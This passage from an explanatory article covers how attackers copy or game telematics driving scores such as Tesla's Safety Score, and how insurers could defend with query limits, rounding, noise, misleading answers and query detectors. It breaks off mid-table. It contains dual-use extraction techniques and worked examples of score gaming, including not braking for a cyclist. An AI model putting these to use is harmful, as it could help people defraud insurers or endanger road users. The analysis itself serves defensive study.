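An attacker can skip the copy and search the predictor directly by trying an input, looking at the output and adjusting the input. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to tabular models that return only a decision, and reports success rates above 90% with few queries per case. *ADBA* (2024) presents a direct search for image classifiers and reports averages below 800 queries per image and medians below 400.

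At 800 queries per image, a direct search would use 45,000 queries on 56 images. That is the largest number that Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber used for one copy, so copying pays off mainly for someone with many inputs to change. (The studies used different models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

A surrogate is more worthwhile if building it takes no queries to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used up to 20 other image classifiers as surrogates and searched for the best way to combine them. With 20 surrogates, almost every attack produced the chosen class within 50 queries. A driver has no ready-made surrogates like these unless other insurers publish similar formulas.

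Using a web service to find one day with a Safety Score of 90 took six queries, including the two that started the search, while recovering the whole formula took nine. Someone with a second target score would therefore need fewer queries if they copied the formula first, and could also use the copy to find the easiest day.

Direct queries can also attract attention. Zhao and colleagues note that monitoring can detect the large number of queries that many extraction attacks on financial models require, though these may be hard to distinguish from ordinary high-frequency trading. An attacker who copies a model still has to make those queries, but can then search the copy as much as they like without querying the original again.

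### One score a day

A driver can search directly by changing a habit and watching the score, but with one final score a day, chance can easily hide the effect. Suppose the driver who scored 80.7 stops speeding the next day. If nothing else changed, the score would rise to 83.6. But if hard braking happens to rise from 2% to 2.5% that day, the score falls to 79.3. A driver who looked only at the scores might think that giving up speeding had lowered the score.

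Here a copy helps without requiring extra queries. It uses every percentage from every recorded day, so it can separate the effects of speeding and braking, provided they haven't always changed together. The copy therefore helps the driver interpret scarce data, even if the driver never runs a long search on it.

A driver can safely search for a better score directly on the road, for example by trying gentler braking. The main difficulty is that drivers get few scores to learn from, though apps that score each trip provide more. In the policy with four sub-scores, a driver who could see the exact sub-scores could work out all the weights from three sufficiently different trips, because the weights of an average add up to 1.

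### Pooling scores from many drivers

Drivers who share their records can learn much more than any one of them could alone. A thousand drivers who each get one score a day would have about 30,000 observations a month. Their records would also cover night shifts, motorways and crowded city streets without anyone changing their routine.

Variety in the driving is often more useful than the number of scores. In the earlier example, one driver's unsafe following was always ten times their hard braking, so the attacker could learn only the combined effect of the two. Each percentage point of hard braking, together with the ten points of unsafe following that came with it, added 0.249 to the sum in the formula. Suppose a second driver's unsafe following is always thirty times their hard braking, and the combined effect is 0.287. The 0.038 difference comes from 20 extra percentage points of unsafe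 following, so each point has a weight of 0.0019. Subtracting ten times that weight from 0.249 leaves 0.230 for hard braking.

Pooling works only if the drivers' scores come from the same formula. Tesla's insured customers may be scored with different versions of the formula, and another insurer's score might depend on the car or home address, so the group would have to record those details too.

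A cap on each person's queries does little to stop a group of people from pooling their results. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes a monitor that estimates how much users could have learned, both individually and by colluding. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that keeping a classifier secret leads people to try to learn it, so secrecy doesn't prevent them from adapting to it.

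### Accuracy where the search ends

The surrogate at the traffic junction disagreed with the controller on about a fifth of decisions, but it was accurate enough for the attack because the attacker only had to raise the queue numbers. A driver aiming for a score of 90 needs a more accurate copy, since any error in the copy at the chosen input can make the real score miss 90.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found that copies of image classifiers reproduced the originals' correct answers much better than their mistakes. If this also holds for driving scores, someone trying to exploit an insurer's mistakes would be relying on the copy where it is least accurate. But how well a copy reproduces a mistake probably depends on the kind of mistake. A copy might miss an odd exception in a large forest of decision trees, while the nine-query copy of the Safety Score reproduces its small penalty for tailgating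 exactly.

The copy's accuracy also depends on which profiles the attacker queries. In Fischer's simulation, choosing profiles where the copy seemed likely to be most wrong gave the best results for young drivers. Among the sweeps, though, choosing starting profiles at random did at least as well as the alternatives across all customers. A driver with one target needs the copy to be accurate only near that target.

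### Copies of predictors in use

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an extraction of a driving-risk predictor that an insurer or road authority uses. The closest published case is Milliman's copy of an insurer's car-insurance prices. Milliman collected 20,000 quotes from a website and trained a combination of decision trees on them, without knowing the insurer's formula or which variables it used. On quotes the copy hadn't seen, its average error was 4%. Half of its estimates were within 3.2% of the real price, and 0.7% were off by more than 20%.

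That is accurate enough to be useful to a rival insurer, since Milliman says competing prices often differ by 10 to 30%. It would be less useful for getting just below a particular price. The quotes were also based on facts such as the customer's age, home and car, not on driving records. Price websites will quote for a customer who doesn't exist, but a telematics score requires someone to drive.

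Researchers have also queried live insurance systems without copying them. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) audits insurance quotes in Italy, following a 2021 study of how gender and birthplace affected prices. An auditor can find out whether birthplace changes a quote by comparing the quotes directly.

The other experiments closest to this subject used research models. Saleh and colleagues trained the traffic-light controller they attacked, and Poudel and Li copied traffic forecasting models that accepted any input. The gap may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, since 47 of the 97 model-stealing papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed concern image classifiers. Secrecy may also contribute, because Milliman says some insurers try to reverse engineer their competitors' prices, and an insurer that succeeded would have little reason to publish the result.

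## When a better score means safer driving and when it does not

A driver can use an accurate copy to find which days would score 90, but not which of those days are safer. The driver who scored 80.7 can reach 90 by becoming less likely to crash, or by making changes that leave the risk of a crash the same or increase it.

### Gaming, improvement and false data

R is the number of crashes expected from a driver over a fixed period, such as a month, given how, where and how much they drive. Suppose the driver changes something, the score rises, and R becomes R′. The change is a real improvement if R′ < R. It is gaming if R′ ≥ R and the car recorded the driving correctly. The recording condition separates gaming, in which the driver really does drive differently, from sending in false data, which also raises the score but leaves the risk the same.

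*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives a similar definition for a whole population. A rule encourages improvement if the real outcome gets better on average once people have adapted to the rule, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because the definition uses an average, a rule may still count as encouraging improvement if nine drivers leave more room and one stops braking for cyclists.

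R counts crashes per month because a driver could lower a count per mile by adding easy miles to the same dangerous trip. The definition also doesn't require the risk to fall by as much as the score suggests. In Tesla's formula, the predicted collision frequency is 24% lower at a score of 90 than at 80.7. A driver who goes from 80.7 to 90 has still improved if their risk fell by only 5%.

### Why a feature can predict crashes without causing them

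In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who learn of the rule can buy many books that nobody reads.

Hard braking has a similar problem. Suppose an attentive driver meets one emergency a month and a distracted driver meets ten. Both brake hard every time, and one emergency in 1,000 still ends in a crash. The distracted driver both brakes hard and crashes ten times as often, so hard braking predicts crashes very well.

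If the distracted driver starts paying attention and meets only one emergency a month instead of ten, hard braking and crashes both fall by 90%. But suppose the driver stays distracted and just stops braking hard, so that one emergency in ten ends in a crash. Expected crashes then rise from 0.01 a month to 1. A formula fitted to past driving gives the driver a better score in the second case, because drivers who rarely braked hard in the past usually met few emergencies.

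### Leaving more room

Tesla advises drivers that a safe following distance reduces the need to brake with excessive force. For example, two cars are travelling at 60 mph when the one in front brakes to a stop at 0.35 g, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. With a one-second gap, avoiding a collision requires the second driver to brake at 0.40 g, which counts as hard braking. With a three-second gap, 0.25 g is enough, and the score doesn't change.

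Drivers who leave more room ahead brake hard less often, so their score improves even though the formula gives unsafe following very little weight. The larger gap also leaves a margin if they react late, so the better score reflects safer driving.

### Not braking for a cyclist

If a car spends 200 seconds of the day slowing down, including two seconds of hard braking for a cyclist, hard braking makes up 1% of that time. This lowers the driver's score by 4.9 points on an otherwise clean day. Under the formula Tesla used at the score's launch in 2021, it lowered the score by 2.0 points. A driver who doesn't brake for the cyclist but luckily misses them keeps the full 100.

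This is the worst kind of gaming, because the car may hit the cyclist. Even a perfect copy of the predictor does not reveal the danger, since it correctly predicts a higher score for the day without the braking.

### Driving extra miles

Tesla averages the daily scores by miles driven, so a driver can raise the average after a bad day by driving extra easy miles. Suppose someone drives 50 miles at a score of 80.7 and then, on another day, 46 unnecessary miles at a score of 100. The average rises to 90. But by the formula's estimates, the extra miles also raise the expected number of collisions over the two days by 46%, because they add some risk and don't make the first 50 miles any safer.

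Dilution also works within a day, since hard braking is measured as a share of all braking above 0.1 g. A driver who brakes hard for 4 of 200 braking seconds has a 2% share and, on an otherwise clean day, a score of 89.0. Adding 17 seconds of gentle braking, which could take only a trip or two around the block, lowers the share to 1.84% and raises the score to 90.

Drivers could raise their score even more easily in the launch version by driving extra miles, because it counted forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles. One warning on an otherwise clean ten-mile day gave a score of 50.5. Ten more miles without a warning raised it to 83.8.

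### Handing miles to the car

Because Tesla counts miles driven under FSD as 100, the driver with a manual score of 80.7 reaches 90 when FSD drives about 48% of the miles:

0.48 × 100 + 0.52 × 80.7 ≈ 90

The driver doesn't have to change how they drive manually. Whether this is gaming the score depends on how often the car crashes when this driver is supervising FSD.

The formula allows a more precise answer. Counting a mile as 100 amounts to assuming 0.328 collisions per million miles, the rate for perfect manual driving. The driver's own predicted rate is 0.663. If we accept that estimate, and the assisted miles would have been as risky as the rest, there are several possibilities:

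- If the true rate under FSD is 0.328, the risk has fallen by as much as the score implies.
- If it lies between 0.328 and 0.663, the driver has improved, but by less than the score implies.
- If it is 0.663 or more, the driver has gamed the score, perhaps without meaning to.

Tesla announces the rule without giving a crash rate for assisted miles. A useful comparison with manual driving would have to cover similar roads, since drivers may mostly use assistance on easier roads. It would also have to include crashes just after the driver takes over. Tesla excludes the five seconds after disengagement from the manual score, so hard braking in those seconds doesn't lower it.

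Tesla has changed its treatment of assisted miles before. At launch, miles on Autosteer counted in the average and in the warning rate. Tesmanian, a Tesla news site, reported in 2022 that version 1.2 had removed them from both. Version 3.0 counted assisted miles in the main score again, with a value of 100.

### Reporting false data

If a driver who scores 80.7 gets a false record that scores 90, the predicted collision frequency falls by 24%, but the driving is as dangerous as before. A perfect copy of the predictor would not help the insurer here, because the predictor scored the reported features correctly and the error is in the record. Fixing this requires checking the data, unlike gaming, which requires changing what the score rewards.

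### What would show that risk had fallen

One driver's crash record can't show whether a change made their driving safer or only raised their score. At 0.663 collisions per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would average one collision about every 126 years, so even a large improvement in safety wouldn't show up in a few years of data.

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which an insurer offered a discount for a high score to a randomly chosen half of a large group of drivers, then compared the number and severity of collisions in the two halves. Random choice matters because the drivers who respond most to a discount may already be the careful ones. Each half would have to drive about 350 million miles, or roughly 29,000 drivers for a year, to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.663 to 0.502 collisions per million miles, which is the difference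 between scores of 80.7 and 90.

An experiment on assisted driving could work the same way, with a random half of drivers getting FSD. Counting near misses would give an answer sooner, but only if a near miss still indicates the same risk once drivers start trying to avoid being recorded in one.

### What drivers said after the 2021 launch

When Tesla launched the score, drivers who wanted the test version of Full Self-Driving had a strong reason to aim for 100. Vice, a news site, quoted one driver who claimed to be raising his score by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light, and by circling the block a few times before going home. His two methods are examples of the second and third cases above.

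CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* describes a milder conflict. The writer stopped quickly at a light that had just turned yellow and scored 97 for the day instead of 100. A few days later, he reported losing 2.1% at another yellow light and 2.7% for stopping at a crosswalk where children were starting to cross. He joked that the score encouraged people to run yellow lights and drive through crosswalks, but he had braked in all three cases. He also said he was driving more cautiously than ever and thought some of the new habits could last.

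These accounts show that some drivers noticed the incentive, but not how many acted on it. People are more likely to post about a strange penalty than an uneventful drive, and nobody checked the story about the cyclist. Drivers can also be wrong about why they lost points. The writer said he barely touched the brake at the crosswalk, yet braking counts as hard only if the car loses more than 6.7 mph in one second. Either he braked harder than he thought or something else lowered the score.

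The evidence for a benefit is no better. CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) is speculation, as its title suggests. Its writer lost points for aggressive turning but couldn't work out where it had happened.

### The exemption for yellow lights

Version 2.0 of Tesla's Safety Score stopped counting hard braking when the car detects a yellow light. Tesla North's *Tesla Launches Safety Score Beta 2.0 with Added Scoring Factors* (2023) reported the change on 24 March 2023, about a year and a half after the score's launch. The definition of hard braking in version 1.2 had no such exception.

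Tesla gave no reason for the changes, either in the list that Electrek reproduced or in its published definitions for versions 2.1 and 2.2. Electrek, which covers electric cars, suggested that Tesla was responding to customers' complaints about their premiums, which is plausible but is the site's own inference.

The exemption is narrow. In versions 2.1 and 2.2, it applied only to cars with a recent enough computer, and only if the car detected the light. Tesla warned that bad weather, darkness or a blocked camera could prevent detection, in which case the braking would still count. The definitions make no exception for braking for a cyclist or at a crosswalk.

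If hard braking at a detected yellow light doesn't lower the score, drivers no longer gain by running the light. But the exemption also removes the penalty for drivers who brake hard there because they approached too fast. Only crash data could show which effect on safety is larger.

### When all adaptation counts as gaming

Researchers call this kind of problem strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues model it as a game in which an institution publishes a yes-or-no rule and people can then change their features to get a yes. A person makes a change only if the benefit outweighs the effort or money it takes. Both sides know the rule and what each change takes, and the institution wants to give each person the decision they deserved before they changed anything.

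Their main positive result covers costs of the form

cost(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where x is the person's original input and y the changed one. A simple case is the school that counts books, where moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy, given enough examples. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist.

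The algorithm raises the score threshold to account for gaming. Suppose an insurer wants to reward everyone who would naturally score at least 90, and the discount is large enough that drivers will game their scores by up to five points to get it. The insurer sets the threshold at 95, so drivers who would naturally score 90 can just reach it, but those who would score 89 can't.

This model works well for driving extra miles, which doesn't make the driver any more deserving of a discount. It works poorly for leaving more room, because the insurer in the model is trying to judge how the driver drove before, so a driver who has become safer gets no credit for it. Raising the score required for a discount also means that a safe driver with a natural score of 92 has to game the score to get a discount they already deserved.

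### Rules that reward real effort

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat some ways of improving a score as desirable and ask when a rule can encourage them. In their model, each person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The institution sees only the resulting features but knows how much each action changes them.

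Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Cheating may raise the test mark faster than studying does, and copying may raise the homework mark faster. But studying raises both marks, so a teacher who weights them correctly can still make studying the best choice.

The same thing can happen with a driving score. Suppose one unit of effort has these effects, in percentage points, on hard braking and unsafe following (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show how much each action reduces the sum in Tesla's formula, first with the current weights and then with the weight for unsafe following doubled.

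| Action | Hard braking | Unsafe following | Current weights | Following weight doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave more room | −0.2 | −10 | 0.065 | 0.084 |
| Don't brake for hazards | −0.3 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Drive extra miles two seconds behind a lorry | 0 | −15 | 0.028 | 0.057 |

Driving extra miles behind a lorry improves the score because unsafe following is measured as a share of the time spent within three seconds of another vehicle. With the current weights, a driver who cares only about the score does best by not braking for hazards. Doubling the weight for unsafe following makes leaving more room the best choice.

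If gaming were much easier, no choice of weights would help, and the insurer would need to measure something else. Suppose each unit of effort spent on not braking cut hard braking by 0.5 points, and each unit spent on following the lorry cut unsafe following by 25 points. The driver could then match the effect of leaving more room by spending 0.4 units on each, with 0.2 units left over.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some scoring rule that never penalises better features can encourage the desired effort, so can a weighted sum. The Safety Score ranks days by a weighted sum, so an insurer wouldn't need a more complicated formula just to get the incentives right. But it would need to know how drivers' effort changes each feature, which is much harder to find out than how often they brake.

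The model also leaves out a reason real drivers have not to game the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that in car insurance, the driver and the insurer both want to avoid an accident. Wanting to avoid an accident is probably a strong deterrent against ignoring a cyclist, but it does little to discourage a few extra trips around the block.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must also be able to tell causes from effects. Suppose two measurements are related, such as following distance and crashes, and people can directly change only the first. If some rule leads them to improve the second, the first must be a cause of it. If no such rule exists, the second causes the first. A method that always found such a rule, or correctly reported that none existed, would therefore reveal the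 direction of every causal link if used once per link.

The proof assumes that people respond to the rule roughly as well as they can, that changing a cause can always improve its effect, and that the model includes any common causes of the measurements. An insurer may have no record of some of these causes, such as how tired the driver was.

Even a large number of ordinary driving records usually isn't enough to determine which way a causal link runs. Tesla's 26.5 billion miles of data can show precisely how often drivers who brake hard have collisions, but not what happens when drivers brake less hard to improve their scores. Miller and colleagues stress that the problem can be solved, but solving it requires causal evidence, such as the experiment with discounts.

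A score can also encourage safer driving without measuring its causes directly. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the rule uses only a feature that has no effect on the outcome, and people still improve because changing that feature together with a real cause is easier than changing it alone. Hard braking may work this way for most drivers, since leaving a bigger gap is an easier and less frightening way to avoid it than ignoring a hazard.

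### How hiding the rule can hurt the institution

Keeping a formula secret to stop drivers from gaming it can increase an institution's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* shows how this can happen when the institution uses a raised threshold like the one Hardt and colleagues propose. The paper defines the price of opacity as the institution's error rate when people adapt to a rule they have estimated from examples, minus its error rate when they adapt to the real rule.

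Suppose the insurer sets its threshold at 95, expecting drivers with a natural score of 90 or more to reach it. A driver with a natural score of 91 believes the threshold is 93, raises their score only to that point, and misses a discount the insurer wanted them to have. Small errors matter because everyone aims just past where they think the threshold is, so a slightly wrong guess can leave a large group below it.

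The paper proves that secrecy must increase the institution's errors if

P(E) > 2 × (e + ε)

Here P(E) is the share of people whose result differs because they are guessing, e is the lowest error rate any rule of the same type could achieve with informed people, and ε is the institution's extra error from learning its rule on limited data. If the condition fails, secrecy may hurt or help.

In a simulation with 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few examples, and still about 4 when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving applicants lost an approval they would have got under a public rule. But the applicants' responses were simulated, and "deserving" meant having a good risk score from the site, not having repaid a loan.

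For driving, the result fits a secret score with a discount threshold that the insurer has raised to allow for gaming. It applies less well to premiums that fall gradually as the score rises, where a small mistake raises the premium only slightly. It also assumes, like the model of Hardt and colleagues, that adapting never makes anyone more deserving. But a driver who can't see the formula may leave more room and slow down, which could reduce crashes even if the driver misses the discount.

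*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to encouraging real improvement by considering people who may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another. This is closer to the position of most insured drivers, who know roughly what counts against them but not how much it counts or whether changing it would make them safer.

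## Limiting queries and blurring outputs

An insurer that keeps its formula secret must still give customers a score or a price, and each one it releases narrows down what the formula could be. To limit this, the insurer can release fewer outputs or make each one less precise. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short guide to the attack, rates copying as relatively easy when a service has no access controls or query limits. A simple count gives an upper limit on the protection either measure could provide.

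### How few outputs could be enough

Suppose the attacker knows the form of the Safety Score and wants its nine parameters to a precision of ten bits each. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits narrow a parameter to one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equal slices of its plausible range. If the attacker knew that the hard-braking factor was between 1 and 1.5, ten bits would fix it to within 0.0005. For all nine parameters the attacker needs 90 bits, enough to pick one formula out of 2⁹⁰.

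An output with m possible values can sort the candidate formulas into at most m groups. After k outputs there are at most mᵏ groups, so the attacker can't single out one formula unless

mᵏ ≥ 2⁹⁰, or k ≥ 90 / log₂(m)

Each output carries at most log₂(m) bits. Clever queries don't raise this limit, because the attacker still has only the outputs to tell one formula from another.

| Output | Possible values | Bits, at most | Fewest outputs | If daily | If monthly |
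| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score to two decimal places | 10,001 | 13.3 | 7 | 1 week | 7 months |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 14 | 2 weeks | 14 months |
| One of three bands | 3 | 1.6 | 57 | 8 weeks | 4 years 9 months |
| Discount or no discount | 2 | 1 | 90 | 3 months | 7 years 6 months |

Query limits and rounding multiply each other's effect. If an insurer switched from daily whole-number scores to monthly score bands, the minimum time needed to copy its formula would rise from two weeks to almost five years. If it also changed the formula every year, one driver could never collect enough bands to copy any version.

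These numbers are lower bounds, and a real driver would usually need many more outputs. A driver whose whole-number scores all fall between 85 and 95 sees only 11 different values, which raises the minimum from 14 outputs to 27. A driver who earns the discount on 90% of days learns about half a bit from each day's answer, so 90 bits would take about 192 days. That estimate assumes every day reveals something new, which a regular commute doesn't. The bound also doesn't provide a method for reaching it. Seven scores with two decimal places carry enough bits in principle, but the recovery from exact scores used nine.

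However, few drivers need all nine parameters. In the earlier example, about eleven yes-or-no queries were enough to find how much hard braking the discount allows, to within 0.01 of a percentage point. Drivers who pool their results also need much less time, since 90 drivers get 90 answers a day. If a price website allowed each visitor ten quotes a day, one visitor would need five and a half years to collect the 20,000 quotes that Milliman used, but 200 visitors would need ten days.

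The insurer also has to count every output it releases, including bills. Tesla updates the day's score after every trip, so four trips give four readings. If the premium follows the score to the nearest cent and can fall anywhere between $100 and $200, each bill has 10,001 possible values, and rounding the score in the app hides very little.

### What a whole-number score hides

Hard braking of 0, 1 and 2% gives exact scores of 100, 95.12 and 88.98. The ratio of the second drop to the first is the published factor, 1.259. Rounding to whole numbers changes the scores to 100, 95 and 89. The drops become 5 and 6, so the attacker gets a factor of 6/5 = 1.20.

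The mistake matters most far from the observed days. At 5% hard braking, the attacker's copy predicts a score of 62.8, but the real score is 59.3. For a score of 90, the copy gives a hard braking rate of 1.845%, very close to the real figure of 1.849%. The match is partly luck, but 90 also lies between two of the observed scores, which the copy fits to within half a point. So rounding can distort the attacker's estimate of a parameter and still let the attacker accurately find the braking rate that gives the chosen score.

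Wider spacing also improves the estimate of the parameter. Hard braking of 0, 2 and 4% gives rounded scores of 100, 89 and 72, with differences of 11 and 17. Their ratio is 1.545, and since each step is now two percentage points, the factor per percentage point is the square root, 1.243. The rounding errors are no larger than before, but the differences they distort are two to three times as big. Someone using a web service can space the queries as widely as any caps allow, whereas a driver would have to brake dangerously to get a reading at 4%.

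Rounding also protects some features far better than others. It can move a score by up to half a point, and the table shows how much each percentage must change to move the real score by that amount when the score is near 90.

| Feature | Points lost per percentage point | Change worth half a point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard braking | 6.64 | 0.075 percentage points |
| Excessive speeding | 1.13 | 0.44 |
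| Late-night driving | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Unbuckled driving | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Aggressive turning | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Unsafe following | 0.054 | 9.2 |

Whole-number scores therefore hide the weight of unsafe following quite well but barely hide the weight of hard braking. The insurer would want the opposite, because a driver looking for an easy way to raise the score is interested in the features that affect it most. Bands hide both weights better, but they still hide the weight of unsafe following more than that of hard braking. On an otherwise clean day, a band from 80 to 90 covers hard braking from 1.85 to 3.14%, while changing unsafe following from 0 to 100% would move the score by less than the width of that band.

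An attacker with free access to an interface can undo the rounding by finding the point where the rounded score changes. The score drops from 90 to 89 when the real score passes 89.5, which happens at 1.924% hard braking on an otherwise clean day. If the attacker starts with an interval one percentage point wide and halves it with each query, ten queries locate this point to within 0.001. This gives an almost exact equation, as if the service had returned 89.500. The attacker needs nine such equations, some with another bad habit held at a fixed level, so rounding raises the number of queries from nine to about 90 but doesn't limit the final precision. The method fails on the road because one extra second of hard braking in a day can change the percentage by half a point.

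### Tests of rounding and yes-or-no answers

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on the models they had copied by solving equations. Rounding the class probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack, and one of the commercial services they attacked already rounded to five. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that used only the predicted class. A probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values, the same number as a whole-number driving score from 0 to 100.

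Rounding the probabilities to three or four places badly damaged Tramèr and colleagues' attack on most classification trees, because different leaves began to look the same. It had no effect on regression trees, where every leaf predicted a different number. They left those numbers unrounded, noting that rounding them might do more harm to the service's usefulness. An insurer's score is a prediction of this kind. In the earlier tree that imitates Tesla's curve, the leaves that return 97.70, 92.23 and 85.34 would still be distinct if rounded to whole numbers, but a discount threshold of 90 would merge the first two.

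Withholding the number completely had a larger effect. For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 yes-or-no answers on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation-solving. Another method repeatedly trained a copy and queried the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain. It needed 827 answers on average for the copy to agree with the original on over 99% of test inputs. These models had about 41 parameters on average, so the counting bound at ten bits each would be about 410 answers. The second method needed about twice that many, although it was designed to match the original's answers, not to recover its parameters to ten bits. At one answer a day, 827 answers would take more than two years.

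More complicated models took far more answers to copy. Copies of models with several classes needed 26,000 answers on average to agree with the original more than 99.9% of the time, and copies of neural networks needed 108,200 to reach about 99% agreement. Someone with an unrestricted interface can collect that many answers, but no driver could.

Light rounding also did little to prevent copying in later tests on neural networks. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimal places left the copies about as accurate as before, and the best ones were slightly more accurate on average. Rounding to one decimal place weakened the attack without stopping it.

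*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) shows most clearly why a defence should be tested against an attacker who adapts. The attack estimates how a network's output bends by comparing outputs at closely spaced inputs, much as the driver compared scores at 0, 1 and 2%. Rounding the outputs to four decimal places cut the recovery score to 0.33, where 1 is perfect, when the inputs were 0.01 apart, but the score was 0.92 when they were 0.30 apart. The experiment covers one network, and the paper doesn't claim that rounding can never work, but it concludes that testing a defence at one fixed spacing can make it look much stronger than it is.

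*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an earlier attack on neural networks that also overcame rounding by measuring over larger intervals. Rounding had hidden the small differences the attack relied on. Other attacks of this type need only the predicted class. The paper concludes that reducing precision alone does not generally prevent such attacks.

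Blurring the explanations instead of the scores probably won't help much if the attacker can work out the missing part, as Magara and colleagues did with LIME's bin edges.

### Adding noise

Instead of rounding, the insurer could add random noise to each score, say with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. If the service draws fresh noise for every query, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the results. The typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, to half a point after 16 and a tenth of a point after 400.

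The usual defence against repeated queries is to fix the noise for each input, for example by calculating it from the input and a secret key. Repeating a query then returns the same noisy score, so the attacker gains nothing. But the attacker can average the scores of neighbouring inputs instead. Sixteen queries with hard braking from 1.000 to 1.015% have real scores within a tenth of a point of each other but different noise, so averaging works again. The insurer can prevent this by giving neighbouring inputs the same noise, but the noise is then effectively part of the formula, and an attacker can copy it along with the rest.

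Fixing the noise for each input gives no protection against drivers, because no two days of driving have exactly the same percentages. Each day's score gets new noise, and fitting a curve through many days averages it out. If a driver's hard braking varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points while the other features hold steady, 30 scores with two points of noise are enough to estimate the slope for hard braking to within about 0.7 points per percentage point. The real slope is 6.6 near a score of 90. A thousand similar drivers who pooled a month of scores would reduce the error to about 0.02.

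Noise was no better a defense than rounding in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. A small amount of noise reduced the recovery score to 0.33 at the narrow spacing, but at the wide spacing the attack recovered 87.5% of its targets with a score of at least 0.90.

When a predictor returns only yes or no, its operator can add noise by occasionally giving the wrong answer. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested attacks on models that return only a predicted class, with 10% of the answers flipped at random. The paper's own attack still did better than the others, but this comparison doesn't show how much protection the flipping gave. For the nine-parameter score, random flips at that rate would raise the minimum number of answers needed to copy it from 90 to about 170. They would also deny the discount, on any given day, to one in ten of the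 drivers who had earned it.

Noise can also be added during training through differential privacy, a family of methods that limit what a model reveals about any one training record. This would protect the drivers whose trips went into the formula, but not the formula itself. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about the data, but an attacker can still recover its weights.

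### Deliberately misleading answers

More targeted defences add errors designed to damage a copy as much as possible. Xiao (2025), in *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, tested two of these on image classifiers. GRAD2 alters the returned probabilities to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. Adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers mainly to inputs that look unlike the training data. Xiao compared them with Xiao's own defence, SNE, which leaves the answers alone and trains the original model to have larger weights, because such models should in theory be harder to learn.

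The table shows the fidelity of copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing. All three attacks used an improved training method that Xiao also developed.

| Attack | No defence | GRAD2 | Adaptive misinformation | SNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFME (invented images) | 94.3% | 62.0% | 88.6% | 29.5% |
| MAZE (invented images) | 96.5% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 72.8% |
| ActiveThief (real images) | 86.3% | 79.6% | 84.5% | 72.9% |
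| Accuracy lost by the original, in percentage points | – | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The misleading answers lowered fidelity by less than seven points, except for GRAD2 against DFME. They had no effect against the ordinary version of ActiveThief on this classifier. SNE did much better on this classifier, but on a second set of images it lowered the fidelity of ordinary ActiveThief copies only from 83.5 to 83.4%. Xiao suggests that SNE is weaker against ActiveThief because the theory behind SNE assumes artificial training data. A driver's queries are real days of driving, so the ActiveThief results are probably more relevant.

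Misleading answers are also a poor fit for a score that sets a price. If customers pay according to the altered score, that score is the one an attacker wants to copy. If they pay according to the true score, the insurer is showing customers false numbers, and their bills will eventually reveal this. The insurer would also have to decide whom to mislead. Adaptive misinformation targets unusual inputs, so it could mislead honest customers with unusual driving patterns, such as night-shift nurses.

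### Detecting an attacker from the queries

An insurer could give everyone precise scores and try to spot anyone using them to build a copy. PRADA, a detector published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the user's earlier ones. An honest user's distances should follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes queries by slightly altering old ones produces a different pattern, and PRADA raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from the curve.

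HODA measures how hard each query is for the model. The model's owner saves several snapshots of the classifier during training. An input is easy if the early snapshots already give the final answer, and hard if the answer settles only in the late ones. Honest users mostly send easy inputs because their data resembles the training data. Attackers who use other data send very few easy ones. HODA compares each user's mix of easy and hard queries with the normal mix, and flags the user if the difference exceeds a set amount.

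In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) compared the two detectors with a third, VarDetect, on a classifier for ten kinds of object. They simulated 10,000 honest users, and 10,000 attackers for each of four attacks. Two attacks altered a small set of real images, and two used natural photographs from other collections.

| Detector | Queries seen | False alarms | Altered images detected | Natural photographs detected |
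| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
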